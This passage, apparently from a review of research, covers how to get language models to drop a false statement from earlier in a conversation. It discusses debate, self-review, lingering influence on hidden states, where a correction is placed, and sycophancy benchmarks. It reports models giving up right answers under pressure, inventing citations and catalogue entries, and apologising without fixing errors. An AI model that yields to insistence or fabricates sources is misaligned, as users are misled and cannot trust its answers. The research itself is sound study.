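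This beat all five alternatives on every dataset, but only by one to three points over the strongest. On the two multiple-choice sets of 300 questions each, the lead was four questions on one and six on the other. When Fang and colleagues removed the debate and gave the judge only the opening arguments, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 76.3% on one set and from 79.3% to 75.0% on the other. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had scored 78.3% and 74.7%, so arguing for preset answers did little good without the debate.

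In a separate test on true-or-false claims, copies defending the false side conceded to the critic in just over a third of cases. Copies defending the true side conceded in about a quarter, although they were told to hold their position. So in the case of the false citation, if the model abandons the article under pressure, that is only weak evidence against it. The method also needs a list of candidates, and no copy will argue for 1890 unless someone puts it on the list.

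Debate has performed less well in other comparisons. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared debate without preset stances with simple voting, where the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. With nine responses each on school maths problems, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting 88.2%. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, tried the same kind of debate on prompts with a planted misleading sentence, such as a claim that most people think the wrong option is correct. On finance questions, debate did not raise average accuracy for any of the four models, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 49.8%. Neither study used preset stances, so they don't refute Fang and colleagues, but they show that more discussion does not by itself remove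 a falsehood that every participant has read.

Lyu and colleagues also compared warning the model about bias with rewriting the prompt to remove the bias. On the finance questions, the warning raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 49.4% to 54.9%, and rewriting raised it to 85.3%. The warning helped GPT-4o more, raising its accuracy from 61.5% to 72.0%, but rewriting raised it to 95.0%. In a healthcare test with several misleading sentences in each prompt, GPT-4o answered none of 100 questions correctly with or without the warning, and 88 after rewriting. This is an easier case than a false answer the model has been defending, because the researchers planted the misleading sentences and the model had not adopted them in earlier replies.

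### Listing what is not in the picture

*What if...?* (Kim, Kim and Ro, 2024) applies a related method to models that read images. The model first lists objects, attributes and relationships that would be plausible in a picture but are absent. A separate program scores how well each phrase matches the image and discards those that match too closely or hardly at all. The model then answers the user's question under an instruction to avoid the remaining phrases. In one example, the user asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry. Without the list in its prompt, InternVL 1.5 described the jam as deep red. With the list, it replied that the image showed no jam.

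All six models improved on a test of telling similar pictures apart. GPT-4V went from 44.0% to 48.7%, about seven more pairs out of 150. On questions about whether an object is present, accuracy rose for five models and fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT, from 86.5% to 85.6%. These tests ask about a picture with no false conversation beforehand, and Jiang and colleagues did not try the keyword method on their MM-Snowball dialogues. Applying the method to text also calls for caution, since Shnaidman found that even a message rejecting a false option made models somewhat more likely to choose it.

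### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

The doubt instruction is a short form of self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without search, documents or human feedback. The early results were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The wording of the prompt mattered in some cases. On a commonsense test, GPT-4-Turbo scored 84.0% without any review. After one review, it scored 81.5% when the prompt told it to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and 74.5% when the prompt asked it to find the problems if the answer was wrong.

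In another version, the researchers used the known answers to stop the model from revising correct answers, and accuracy rose on every test. A user who has found a reliable source is in a similar position, because they already know the answer is wrong when they ask for a review. But the gains are smaller than they appear. GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% of its errors on the five-option commonsense questions in at most two attempts, while blind guessing among the four remaining options would correct 50% in two attempts. On the maths problems, where guessing hardly helps, it corrected about 35%. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, treats this setup as an upper limit, because a model that cannot fix an answer with this help will not fix it without the help.

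Newer models do better on some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports higher overall accuracy from self-correction, especially in complex reasoning, though its 11 methods include some that use outside help or extra training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested review without either. Their figures allow a calculation of how many initially wrong answers became right:

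| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro for the last column) | 100% | 9% | 16% |

Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. This is hard, but a model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, here with multiple-choice answers. Stav and colleagues found that reviews helped most on tasks that two other models judged to involve much reasoning or allow checking.

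The model has no comparable way to check an opening date. It could test 1882 against its claim that the bridge is older than the Eiffel Tower, but it derived that claim from 1882. The low rates in the last column are therefore a more realistic guide than the SAT results, though perhaps too pessimistic, since models often lack the knowledge to answer these questions. Reviews on this exam also overturned many right answers, which a later section discusses.

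It is unclear whether stronger models are better at this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li (2026), in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate because the errors of stronger models were deeper. The BBEH column is consistent with that explanation, because the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, but the SAT column is not.

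### The same error in someone else's words

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, when the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model corrected it. When the same statement stood in the model's reply, the model ended the reply there. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

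$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28.4% of the time after its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and models trained for long reasoning showed little or none.

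Adding "Wait" after the error, inside the model's reply, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 57% correct to 90%, about the same as the related reasoning model R1. Most chat products don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and typing "Wait" as a new message is a different intervention that Tsui did not test. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models can recover from an error within a single reply, so the blind spot is far from absolute.

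The size of the effect depends heavily on the planted errors, many of which were trivial. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, in maths and in questions of fact. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message. This is a minimum for how often a model knows enough to catch its own mistake, but it suggests that moving the error into a user's message will correct few natural hallucinations.

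The experiment also differs from a conversation like the one about 1882, where the error is in an earlier, finished reply and the user asks about it in a new message. Tsui's two conditions changed the speaker and the position of the error at the same time, so they can't show what happens in this intermediate case. A user can still easily try the idea by opening an empty chat and asking, "A draft text cites this article. Can you confirm that it exists?" This combines a reset with a doubt instruction, so if it works, the reset may be the reason.

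### Replies that only look corrected

A model can comply with a supposition and return to its error as soon as the supposition ends. Gemini 3 Pro did something like the reverse when it treated the actual year as a hypothetical. In the citation example, the model may correctly explain why the searches would fail if the article did not exist, and still cite it in the final text. The user can check for this by asking, "Leave the assumption aside. Which sources for the opening year would you list now?" The question does not name the article, so a model that brings it up again does so unprompted.

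The model may also drop one falsehood and invent another. If told to assume that the Munro article does not exist, it might apologise and offer another nonexistent article, with a volume and page number. The user can ask "Which catalogue or database lists this source, and what exactly should I search for?" and then run the search, which is essential because the model can invent a catalogue entry too. This failure is often not visible in accuracy figures. Stav and colleagues, for instance, group wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers with those that never changed.

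A model can also apologize without fixing the error, much as GPT-5.2 agreed without fixing it in the Android chart example. If the user asks "Are you sure you've fixed it?", the model may just offer another assurance. A better follow-up is "Write out the complete display text and its sources again", because the user can then check the new text for 1882, the Eiffel Tower comparison and the article.

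This check is still needed when the model explains its mistake well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared six leading models' explanations of an error with their accuracy in separate sessions, and found that good explanations don't always go with accurate answers. A model might explain convincingly how it came to invent the article, then invent it again in the next chat.

### Extra calls and tokens

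Every instruction requires at least one more reply, and the more elaborate methods require many. The counts below follow from the procedures, assuming one round of debate and a separate call for each step.

| Method | Extra model calls |
|---|---|
| Disregard | 1 |
| Doubt or supposition, then a plain question | 2 |
| Criticise the answer, then answer again | 2 |
| Preset-stance debate, two candidate answers | 7 |
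| Preset-stance debate, five candidate answers | 16 |
| Counterfactual Probing, one statement | 5 confidence estimates, plus writing the altered versions |

The debate needs an argument, a criticism and a defence for each candidate, and one final judgement. Counterfactual Probing runs separately on each statement, so a display text with six factual claims needs 30 confidence estimates. Feng reports an average of 3.2 seconds per statement.

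Instructions given inside the conversation also make the model read the whole history each time. With a history of about 1,100 tokens and a 200-token criticism, the model reads about 2,400 tokens to answer a doubt instruction and then a plain question. It reads fewer than 250 in total when asked "When did the Forth Bridge open?" in ten empty chats. In a conversation of 20,000 tokens, it would read more than 40,000 for the same two messages, but still fewer than 250 for the ten empty chats.

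## Why instructions weaken while the false statement stays in view

When the user types "The bridge opened in 1890", that sentence is added to the context, but every sentence containing 1882 is still there. An instruction to doubt the earlier answer or set it aside also leaves the error in place. The success of these repairs therefore depends on how much the error still influences the model's output.

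Most chat models are causal transformers, which gives a reason to expect trouble when a false statement stays in the context. These models process text from left to right, computing hidden states for each token from that token and the ones before it. Later tokens draw on these states through a mechanism called attention, but they can't change them. The model's representation of "probably 1882" in turn 2 therefore stays as it was before the guidebook came up, and the correction can only affect how the model processes the text that follows.

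### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured how much a corrected statement still influences the next answer. The test used 200 short texts built from ten templates. One of them says that the meeting is on Thursday, adds "Correction: The meeting is on Monday", and ends with "To confirm, the meeting is on". Other templates correct a city of residence, a due month or a profession. If $A$ is the old value and $B$ the correct one, the measure is

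$$R = \left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right]_{\text{corrected}} - \left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right]_{\text{control}}$$

The control text begins with "The dinner is on Thursday" instead, so it also contains the word "Thursday" once but doesn't give it as the day of the meeting. $R$ is therefore the pull toward Thursday that comes from the withdrawn statement, beyond the effect of having seen the word.

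In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement multiplied the odds of the old value by about 1.8 to 10, a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats (natural-log units).

The pull measures how much the odds shift from the control text, not how often the model answers wrongly. If the odds of Thursday against Monday were 1 to 50 in the control text, a pull of 0.6 nats would raise them to about 1 to 27, and a pull of 2.3 nats to about 1 to 5. In both cases the model would still answer Monday most of the time. Ding's conclusion that eight models "still prefer" the old value is stronger than this comparison supports.

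The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value, whose odds fell to about a ninth of the control level. The version of the same model without instruction training had a pull of 1.35 nats toward the old value. Instruction training might explain the difference, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also instruction-trained and had a pull of 1.79 nats. The other seven were base models, which predict text without training as assistants, and Ding gave all nine plain text with no user or assistant turns. The pull could be quite different in a chat product.

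Most of Ding's study is about grammar, and this part gives more direct evidence that early representations persist. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer as the thing hunted, until "ran" rules this out. After such a sentence, models were more likely to use the abandoned structure in later, unrelated sentences. The effect was about three quarters as large as it was after a sentence where that structure was correct.

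Ding then replaced the hidden states of "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence that has a comma after "hunted", where the deer never looks like the thing hunted. In the two largest models tested this way, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the effect almost disappeared. For later text, the models had been using states they computed before reaching the word that ruled out the first reading.

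### How the old value reaches the answer

Ding also blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find where the answer got the old value. Blocking the answer from attending to the correcting sentence increased the old value's pull in all nine models, so the correction had been reducing it.

In six models, blocking the answer's access to the original statement did not reduce the pull. The old value must therefore have come through the text in between, including the correction. When Ding stopped all later positions from reading the original statement, the pull mostly disappeared, with at most 21% left in the five models for which Ding gives figures. The sentence "Correction: The meeting is on Monday" doesn't mention Thursday, but the model processes it after reading about Thursday, and the correction's hidden states apparently carry the old value forward.

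The other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, drew on the original statement more directly. Blocking the answer's access to it removed at least half of the pull.

Ding had not predicted the result of a further test. Ding took the hidden states of the false statement from a text where "Mistake:" came before it and put them into the corrected text. In the eight models with a pull toward the old value, at least 72% of the pull remained. When Ding instead took the states of the whole context from the text with the early warning, the pull fell in seven of the eight. So a warning in front of a false statement seems to work mainly by changing how the model processes the text that follows. A correction at the end of a long conversation comes too late to do this.

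Ding blocked and replaced internal states but did not edit conversations, so the effect of deleting a sentence has to be inferred. When someone deletes a sentence, the software has the model process everything after it again. Later text that picked up the old value only through attention would then lose it, but text that states or implies the old value would keep it, whichever route the model uses. In the Forth Bridge dialogue, for example, the model could work out 1882 from the claim that the bridge is seven years older than the Eiffel Tower.

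Deleting one sentence should therefore work well soon after the error and less well once later turns repeat it. Ding concludes more generally that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects. The high recovery rates after deletion in Shnaidman's experiments are consistent with this.

### After the user changes a detail

The meeting examples are only a few sentences long, but Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, followed old values over several turns in dialogues where a user looks for something, such as a restaurant, and changes a detail partway through. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The old value in these dialogues was not a hallucination, because the user wanted it at the time, but the problem for the model is similar because the context contains two values for the same thing and only one applies.

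One experiment used 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. Both dialogues in a pair contained the same two values in the same places, and only a closing cue determined whether the first value still applied. Masking the first value's mention, so that the model could no longer attend to it, lowered the log-odds of that value against the other by an average of 14.7 when it still applied and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. Hiding a value's only mention will always make the value less likely, so neither number means much alone. Comparing them shows that the update more than halved the mention's influence on this scale but did not eliminate it.

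To see how this changes over time, Dokme and Heck masked the old mention and the new mention separately in dialogues with real updates. Let $C_{\text{old}}$ be the support the old value loses when its original mention is masked, and let $C_{\text{new}}$ be the support the new value loses when the new mention is masked. The table gives the difference, $D = C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}$, in log-odds. A positive number means the model depends more on the new mention.

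| Model | At the update | One turn later | Four turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 16.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama, 8B | 8.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 14.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| OLMo, 7B | 8.4 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| Mistral, 24B | 9.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMo, 32B | 8.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen, 72B | 19.2 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama, 70B | 9.3 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

The new mention's large advantage was almost gone after one turn. After four turns, the two mentions had about the same influence in four models. Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and both OLMo models depended more on the old one.

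Four turns after the update, the old mention still had a substantial effect of its own. Masking it lowered the old value's log-odds by 4.7 to 11.6, while masking random text had almost no effect. The results don't show that these models go back to the old value, however, because Dokme and Heck masked only the original mentions and left later repetitions visible. Once the user or the model has repeated the new value, the model no longer depends on its first mention, so $C_{\text{new}}$ can fall even while the model uses the new value correctly. The number of usable events also fell from 727 at the update to 334 four turns later, so the columns describe partly different dialogues.

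Larger models seem to cope better with two competing values. Dokme and Heck built 480 further pairs of dialogues. The two dialogues in each pair differed only in the cue showing which value applied, and a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right value in both. The smallest Qwen model got 2.7% of the pairs right, and the 70B Llama got 72.1%. A user's correction may therefore be enough for a large model but not for a small one while the old value is still in the context.

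They also looked at natural errors, in which a model used an outdated value in a database search. When they repeated the search with the outdated mention masked, Qwen 7B corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) and Llama 8B corrected 47 of 121 (39%). Masking random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%, so the old mention was causing a good share of these errors. Some of the rest may have come from other text that repeated or relied on the old value. The researchers already knew which mention was out of date, information that an automatic repair usually lacks.

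### Bare corrections and explained corrections

If the false answer has to stay in the conversation, the content of the correction becomes important. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) compared a bare statement of the right answer with the same statement followed by an explanation. The study tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The model's built-in reasoning mode was turned off, but the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning before each answer.

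Ni first recorded the model's answers to 100 questions that it had answered correctly only some of the time in earlier tests. For each question the model now got wrong, Ni added a note saying that another participant had given the correct option. A true explanation followed the note in some runs but not in others. Ni also varied what the model could see of its first answer. The table shows how often the model ended on the correct option.

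| What the model reads before the note | No note | Bare correct note | Correct note with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Its own reasoning and wrong answer | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The same text, quoted as another participant's | 15.7% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Its own wrong answer without the reasoning | 29.6% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

With no earlier answer in the context, the bare note usually corrected the answer. When the model's own wrong reasoning was in the context, the same note corrected fewer than one answer in four. Part of this drop is unrelated to the note, because the model also corrected itself less often without it (8.5% instead of 21.4%). After subtracting these rates, Ni finds that the earlier answer still reduced the bare note's effect by about 40 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but the whole likely range, from 15 to 64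 points, is a reduction.

The explanation held up much better. Its gain (the last column minus the first) was 60 to 74 points, whatever the model had read beforehand. The bare note's gain ranged from 59 points with no earlier answer to about 15 when the model saw its own answer, with or without the reasoning. Ni found no reliable loss of effect for explained corrections, although the range includes a loss of 28 points.

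The comparison with the first row has one flaw. Only the prompts that showed an earlier answer ended by asking whether the model wanted to keep or change it, and that question may itself encourage the model to keep it. This problem doesn't affect the explanation's advantage within each row.

Dutta and colleagues tested models that a user had pressed into a false answer, and these models nearly always accepted a bare correction. Ni's model had reached its wrong answer by itself and written out reasons for it. A bare correction may therefore be enough when the falsehood came from the user, but not when the model has argued for it. The two studies used different models and questions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

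For the Forth Bridge, "It was 1890" is a bare correction. A better one would be "The guidebook says that the Prince of Wales opened the bridge on 4 March 1890", because it gives the model something besides the user's word. This goes somewhat beyond Ni's finding, since the explanations in that experiment were arguments for an option, which a model can check step by step, while a date depends on a source. The extension is reasonable because Shnaidman's models responded strongly to a block of trusted evidence.

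Explanations also make false corrections more convincing. When Ni's model could see its own correct reasoning, a wrong note alone changed the answer to a wrong one in 1.9% of cases, compared with 20.5% when the note included a persuasive false explanation. A user who wants to correct an error should give evidence, but the model's agreement afterwards doesn't show that the evidence was sound.

### The position of a correction in the prompt

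Ni's larger experiment tested where advice does the most harm. It gave the model wrong advice on 300 questions that the model almost always answered correctly without advice, with an error rate of 0.9%. The table gives the error rates with advice, averaged over two speakers and two levels of confidence.

| Position of the wrong advice | Bare statement | With a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 11% | 62% |
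| Start of the user's message, before the question | 14% | 67% |
| After the options, just before the model answers | 22% | 40% |

A bare statement had the most influence just before the answer, while an explanation had the most influence before the question. When Ni repeated the test with an independently written prompt, position again had a large effect for explanations, with error rates of 62% when they came before the question and 37% when they came after the options. For bare statements, the difference nearly vanished (13% and 15%), so only the result for explanations is a safe basis for advice.

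The first two rows differ mainly in whether the advice is in the system message or the user's message, and this changed the error rate by only a few points. Advice in the system message had slightly less influence, so moving a correction there to give it more authority would probably achieve little with this model.

The wording made a larger difference. Attributing the advice to the session's organiser or a named professor, rather than to another participant, added about 10 points to the error rate for bare statements and 25 for explained ones. A confident tone added 16 and 27 points respectively, compared with a hedged one.

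These results all come from wrong advice on questions the model could already answer. Correct notes with explanations produced no errors in any position, so there was no difference between positions to measure. Applying the results to corrections is therefore a guess, though an easy one to follow. The user can put the guidebook passage before the question, name the guidebook, and leave out phrases such as "I think" when the source is clear. In a running conversation, the false statements would still come before both the passage and the question.

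### When models withdraw an answer unprompted

A model can also acknowledge its own error before anyone objects. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, call this retraction, whether or not the model then supplies the right answer. To study why it is rare, they collected wrong answers that conflicted with the model's own knowledge. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They put each wrong answer back at the start of the model's reply, let the model continue, and counted how often it retracted the answer.

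On questions about people's professions and birthplaces, Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, the same models retracted 15%, 1.5% and 3%. A 70B Llama model retracted 53% on the profession and birthplace questions. Yang and Jia left out models that write long reasoning before they answer, because those often retract without prompting.

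Yang and Jia then looked for a sign of retraction in the hidden states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate right from wrong answers in other question sets, and applied it to the hidden state at the end of each answer. The probe's score was poor at predicting whether these answers were correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. They call this score the model's belief. A more cautious description is an internal estimate of truth that can contradict the same model's output in a separate session.

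Uncertainty did not work as a substitute. The average entropy of an answer's tokens predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, and disagreement between repeated answers reached 0.533, where 0.5 is chance, so a model can keep an answer it is unsure of.

A steering test showed that the internal estimate helps cause retraction. Yang and Jia averaged the hidden states of right answers ($h^+$) and wrong answers ($h^-$) in the other question sets, and used the difference to change the state $h$ at the last token of a new answer:

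$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Pushing the state toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing it toward "right" reduced retraction to nearly zero.

Steering the models toward "wrong" did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though. In one version with Llama3.1-8B, it raised the share of wrong answers retracted to 97%, but about half of all the answers the model retracted were right. A badly worded instruction might also make a model retract answers indiscriminately. The results were better when the researchers steered only the answers that a separate probe had classified as wrong. The model then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

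Steering changed the hidden state of the answer. A user's next message can't change that state, because the model computed it before the message arrived. This may be one reason why the model often defends 1882 instead of retracting it when a user objects, but Yang and Jia tested only the text immediately after an answer, with no objection from a user.

Their results may also help in choosing what to ask. Llama3.1-8B often stopped right after its answer, which left it no room to detect a conflict. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, retractions rose from 26% to 57% on the birthplace questions but did not rise on the parent questions. Models steered toward "wrong" also tended to write facts such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mistake.

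A user could try something similar by asking for details that would test the date, such as who opened the bridge and on what day, instead of asking "Are you sure?" Nobody has tested this on an established false answer. In the old conversation, the model might invent an opening ceremony in 1882 as readily as it invented the widening, so asking in a new chat is safer.

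## Testing for both repaired and damaged answers

The Forth Bridge user knows which answer is in dispute, but an operator, the person or company running a chat product, usually doesn't know which of the model's answers are wrong. Software that repairs conversations automatically will therefore also change some correct answers into wrong ones, so it can lower overall accuracy even if it fixes many errors.

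### The break-even share of wrong answers

Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong before the repair, $r$ the share of those wrong answers that become right, and $b$ the share of right answers that the repair breaks. The repair gains $wr$ and loses $(1-w)b$, so accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = wr - (1-w)b$$

Setting this to zero gives $w(r+b) = b$, and the break-even share is

$$w^* = \frac{b}{r+b}$$

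If more than $w^*$ of the answers are wrong, the repair raises accuracy. If fewer are wrong, it lowers accuracy.

A hypothetical repair with $r = 0.40$ and $b = 0.10$ fixes 40% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones. Its break-even share is $0.10/0.50 = 0.20$, so it raises accuracy only when more than 20% of the original answers are wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the repair fixes 4 of them and breaks 9 of the other 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If 30 are wrong, it fixes 12 and breaks 7, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. A repair that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a better one, even if $r$ and $b$ stay the same.

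An operator can raise $w$ by repairing only suspicious answers, such as those that a detector flags or a user disputes. If 30% of the flagged answers are wrong, the invented repair fixes more of them than it damages. But the operator would have to measure $r$ and $b$ again on flagged answers, because a model may be less sure of those and change them more easily.

### Right answers that change under challenge

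The FlipFlop experiment, in *Are You Sure?* (2023), challenged models after they had answered classification questions. Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, yet accuracy fell on average for all of them. Both can happen because, when most answers are right, a small share of them can outnumber a larger share of the wrong ones, and a wrong answer that changes may only become a different wrong answer. The most damaging wording of the challenge reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the least damaging one. Those models are now old, but newer studies find the same kind of damage.

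Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often peer answers led models to correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones.

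Going from the mixed group to a unanimous one raised the harmful rate by 47 points and the beneficial rate by 19. The paper bases the claim in its title on this difference, but the comparison is somewhat uneven, because unanimity adds at least five supporters to the wrong answer and only three to the right one. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

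The mixed group is more useful for judging an automatic repair, because the same kind of message followed both right and wrong answers. The last column of this table applies the break-even formula to the published rates.

| Model | Right answers broken ($b$) | Wrong answers repaired ($r$) | Break-even share ($w^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 55.6% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 44.0% | 29% |
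| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 24.4% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 3.2% | 77% |

Gemma changed its answers least often, but it would have needed the highest error rate for those changes to repair more answers than they damaged. The peers' messages were not designed as a repair, and they made the right answer the most popular choice, so a plain "Could you be wrong?" might do worse. Still, the break-even share ranged from 7% to 77%, which suggests that an operator can't rely on a figure measured on another model.

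Large models also give up right answers when someone argues against them. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged correct multiple-choice answers with a coherent argument for a wrong option. Across seven frontier models, between 17.5% and 97.3% of answers changed, and attributing the argument to the model itself raised the share by about 7 points on average. This resembles the instruction to argue for a preset opposing answer. The experiment starts only from right answers, so it measures $b$ but not $r$.

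### Pressure and evidence

A model should not change its answer merely because the user insists, but it often should when the user presents evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured these two kinds of change separately in four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the user gave the model a reference note supporting the right answer.

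Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after the note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and still corrected 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure and still accept evidence, at least to a degree. When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, corrections fell to 53.9% for Llama and 40.0% for Qwen, which is another reason to name the guidebook when correcting the Forth Bridge date.

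These rates don't give a break-even share, because only someone who already knew which answers were wrong could apply the pressure to the right answers and the notes to the wrong ones.

### Resistance at the expense of valid corrections

An operator who sees right answers changing might tell the model to keep its answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested such instructions on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then was told that several other models all disagreed with it. The paper measured resistance, the share of right answers that the model keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the group is right.

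Five prompting methods that demanded an immediate answer fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a prompt called Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo also tried to avoid this tradeoff with a prompt telling the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. Resistance rose by 4.9 points and receptivity fell by 10.7, probably because the model can't tell a confident group that is right from one that is wrong.

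Whether such a tradeoff improves accuracy depends on how often the other side is right. Suppose that in every dispute either the model or the group is right, and let $v$ be the share of disputes in which the group is right. Reflection then changes accuracy by $7.9(1-v) - 15.3v$ points, so it helps only if $v$ is below about 0.34. By the same calculation, the reset policy that lost every valid correction in Dutta and colleagues' test would help only if fewer than about 3% of users' corrections were valid.

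Frontier models from 2026 show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares how often models adopt answers suggested by a user and by a credible source, such as a textbook. In half of the cases, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the users' suggestions and 98% of the credible sources'. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the credible sources'. A test that only measured resistance to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead, although it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. System prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

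Counting every change of answer as open-mindedness is the opposite mistake. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice items with three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. It also measured selectivity, meaning whether an assistant accepts correct suggestions and resists incorrect ones. The assistants varied widely, and those willing to change their answers were not necessarily selective.

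### Methods that improve both sides

Reasoning can improve both rates when the model can work out the answer on its own. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, step-by-step reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on 20 MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics. It had no clear effect on either rate on the 37 subjects that mainly test recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a pattern in the results, which weakens the evidence, but a rater who knew only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

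Qu and colleagues got a less favourable result with smaller models. Reasoning reduced the harmful changes caused by a unanimous wrong group from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct answers. They suggest that the model's initial reasoning stayed in the conversation and reinforced its first answer when it answered again. This fits Ni's finding that a bare correction often fails when the model's wrong reasoning is still in the context. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, asking the model to reconsider lowered harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial ones from 52.7% to 33.4%, mostly because the model returned to its first answer.

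Answering what year the Forth Bridge opened depends on recall, so more reasoning will probably not help. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search or another tool would improve both rates on such questions, because it supplies evidence from outside the group. They did not test this, but Shnaidman's results with trusted evidence are consistent with it.

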